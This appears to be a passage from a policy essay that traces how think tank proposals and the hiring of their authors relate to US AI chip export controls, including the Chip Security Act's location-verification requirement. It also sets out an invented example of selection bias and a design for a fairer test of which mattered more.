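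Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended using location verification. Huizenga later told Ripon Advance that his bill "directly supports" the plan. The bill predates the plan by two months, so he was describing agreement between the two, not the plan's influence on the bill. Ball, who drafted the plan, could have taken the idea from the bill, the think tank papers or the thousands of public responses.

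### The bill's progress and present status

The bill made little progress for ten months. Huizenga offered it as an amendment to other legislation in August 2025, in a version that gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, but it did not become law. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the indictment had given the bill new urgency. Ripon Advance reported a vote of 42 to 0 and Bloomberg Government a voice vote, but neither mentioned any opposition.

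The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March, writing that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, the think tanks had won the technical argument well before the industry admitted it, but that had not been enough to pass the bill.

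The scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese agent then helped it further. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and he testified in Congress in early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credits the scandal with reviving several chip bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, Politico reported in a passage quoted by Political Wire.

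Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act as of 4 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott's approval was the last the act's supporters needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. The final text of the defence bill was still to come. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace there was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill, so the act could still be dropped before members vote.

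Two other bills would travel with it:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; cover remote access to chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, giving those countries 150 days to adopt matching controls |

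The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), grew out of the same debates as the 2022 chip controls. Like Khan and Flynn's 2020 recommendations, it aims for a joint refusal to sell China advanced chipmaking equipment. None of the CSET group is known to be in the executive branch now, so the paper's influence may have outlasted its author's time in office. But American equipment makers complained in 2022 that the first rule left them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, and they would want the Act even if nobody had written a paper about it.

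If Congress passes the location requirement, a future president could not cancel it alone. Its effect would still depend on BIS, which has recently lost many of its licensing staff. BIS would choose among the options, so a Commerce Secretary who disliked the law could choose the certificates.

Nvidia has already taken a step in this direction. It announced at the end of November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

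### Cato's advice on Biden's AI order

Most think tank proposals fail, but failures are much harder to find than successes because few people trace them. In one failed case, the libertarian Cato Institute published the *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders and Presidential Directives* in October 2024, listing orders for the next president to revoke, amend or expand. The handbook recommended amending Biden's AI order, but Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office, 15 weeks later.

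The rest of the handbook shows how easily matches between advice and policy can mislead. Cato also recommended revoking two of Biden's main climate orders, and Trump did so on the same day. It recommended revoking the proclamations behind the steel and aluminium tariffs, and Trump raised those tariffs within months. Counting matches would give Cato a high score on climate and low scores on trade and AI. The difference between these subjects is whether Trump already agreed. He had campaigned against Biden's climate policy and for tariffs, and his party's platform had promised to repeal the AI order.

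A Cato scholar with a White House job would probably have lost this argument too. The selection objection is usually a reason to doubt that officials matter, but it applies equally to papers, because presidents choose advice that suits them just as they choose staff.

### Why people and papers are hard to separate

Officials rarely hire analysts they haven't heard of, and they hear of analysts mainly through their work. The analysts who get government jobs therefore tend to be those whose papers officials have already read. Those papers would have had a better chance than others of becoming policy even if their authors had not been hired.

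An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose think tanks publish 200 proposals and officials read 40 of them closely. The government adopts half of those 40 and hires the people who wrote half, making the two decisions independently. Of the other 160, it adopts one in eight and hires the people who wrote one in ten, again independently. Hiring has no effect on adoption in either group.

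| | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author hired | 20 + 16 = 36 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 33% |
| Author not hired | 20 + 144 = 164 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 17% |

Proposals whose authors took office succeed about twice as often as other proposals, but taking office had no effect on their success. The entire gap comes from which papers officials had read. A researcher who saw only the last column would mistakenly see strong support for the personnel hypothesis.

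Citation studies can also make the reverse mistake of crediting a paper with influence its author had in person. An official may draw on a paper she wrote years before joining the government and argue for its ideas in meetings. Buchanan and Khan brought their own work into the White House, so a government office might cite a CSET paper only because its author worked nearby.

### What a fair test would compare

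A better study would choose proposals before anyone knew which had succeeded. It would pair proposals on the same subject that were written at about the same time and were equally detailed, equally well known to officials and equally agreeable to the president. Only one author in each pair would have taken office. The researcher would then compare how many proposals from each group became policy, and how closely the policy matched them. Details such as a chip threshold would be more informative than broad aims, which the president is likely to have settled already.

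With the shares in the invented example, 17 and 33 per cent, a researcher would need about 110 proposals in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many detailed AI proposals whose authors took office. The table gives a few well-documented cases, most of which are known because someone thought them interesting.

| Proposal | Where its authors were when the government decided | Outcome |
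|---|---|---|
| Refuse licences for advanced chipmaking equipment (CSET, 2020) | Khan was in the administration | Adopted in 2022 |
| Keep selling China chips for civilian use (CSET, 2020) | Khan was in the administration | Reversed for the best AI chips in 2022 |
| Control large purchases of cloud computing (CSET, 2021) | Khan was inside in 2022, outside in 2026 | Left out in 2022, partly adopted in 2026 |
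| License developers of advanced AI (RAND, 2023) | RAND | Not adopted |
| Amend Biden's AI order (Cato, 2024) | Cato | Trump revoked the order |
| Verify the location of chips (think tanks, 2024) | Outside government, as far as is known | In a bill close to passage |

The rows on Khan's work come closest to a matched comparison because they have the same author. His advice on civilian sales did not prevail even though he was in the administration, and his advice on cloud computing got further after he left. But the government may have arrived at the cloud rule without looking at his paper, since Chinese companies were renting chips in Malaysia and a competent official could have seen the gap.

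People who almost took office would make a cleaner comparison group than authors in general, because officials had read their work and wanted to hire them, which makes them nearly as visible as the people who took the jobs. The White House withdrew Landon Heid's nomination to run the licensing side of BIS, for example, and Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI within days. A researcher could compare what happened to their earlier proposals with what happened to the proposals of those who got the jobs. The reason for each withdrawal would matter, since dropping a candidate for his opinions is evidence of what the president wants, while dropping one over a former employer, as reportedly happened to Burns, is closer to chance.
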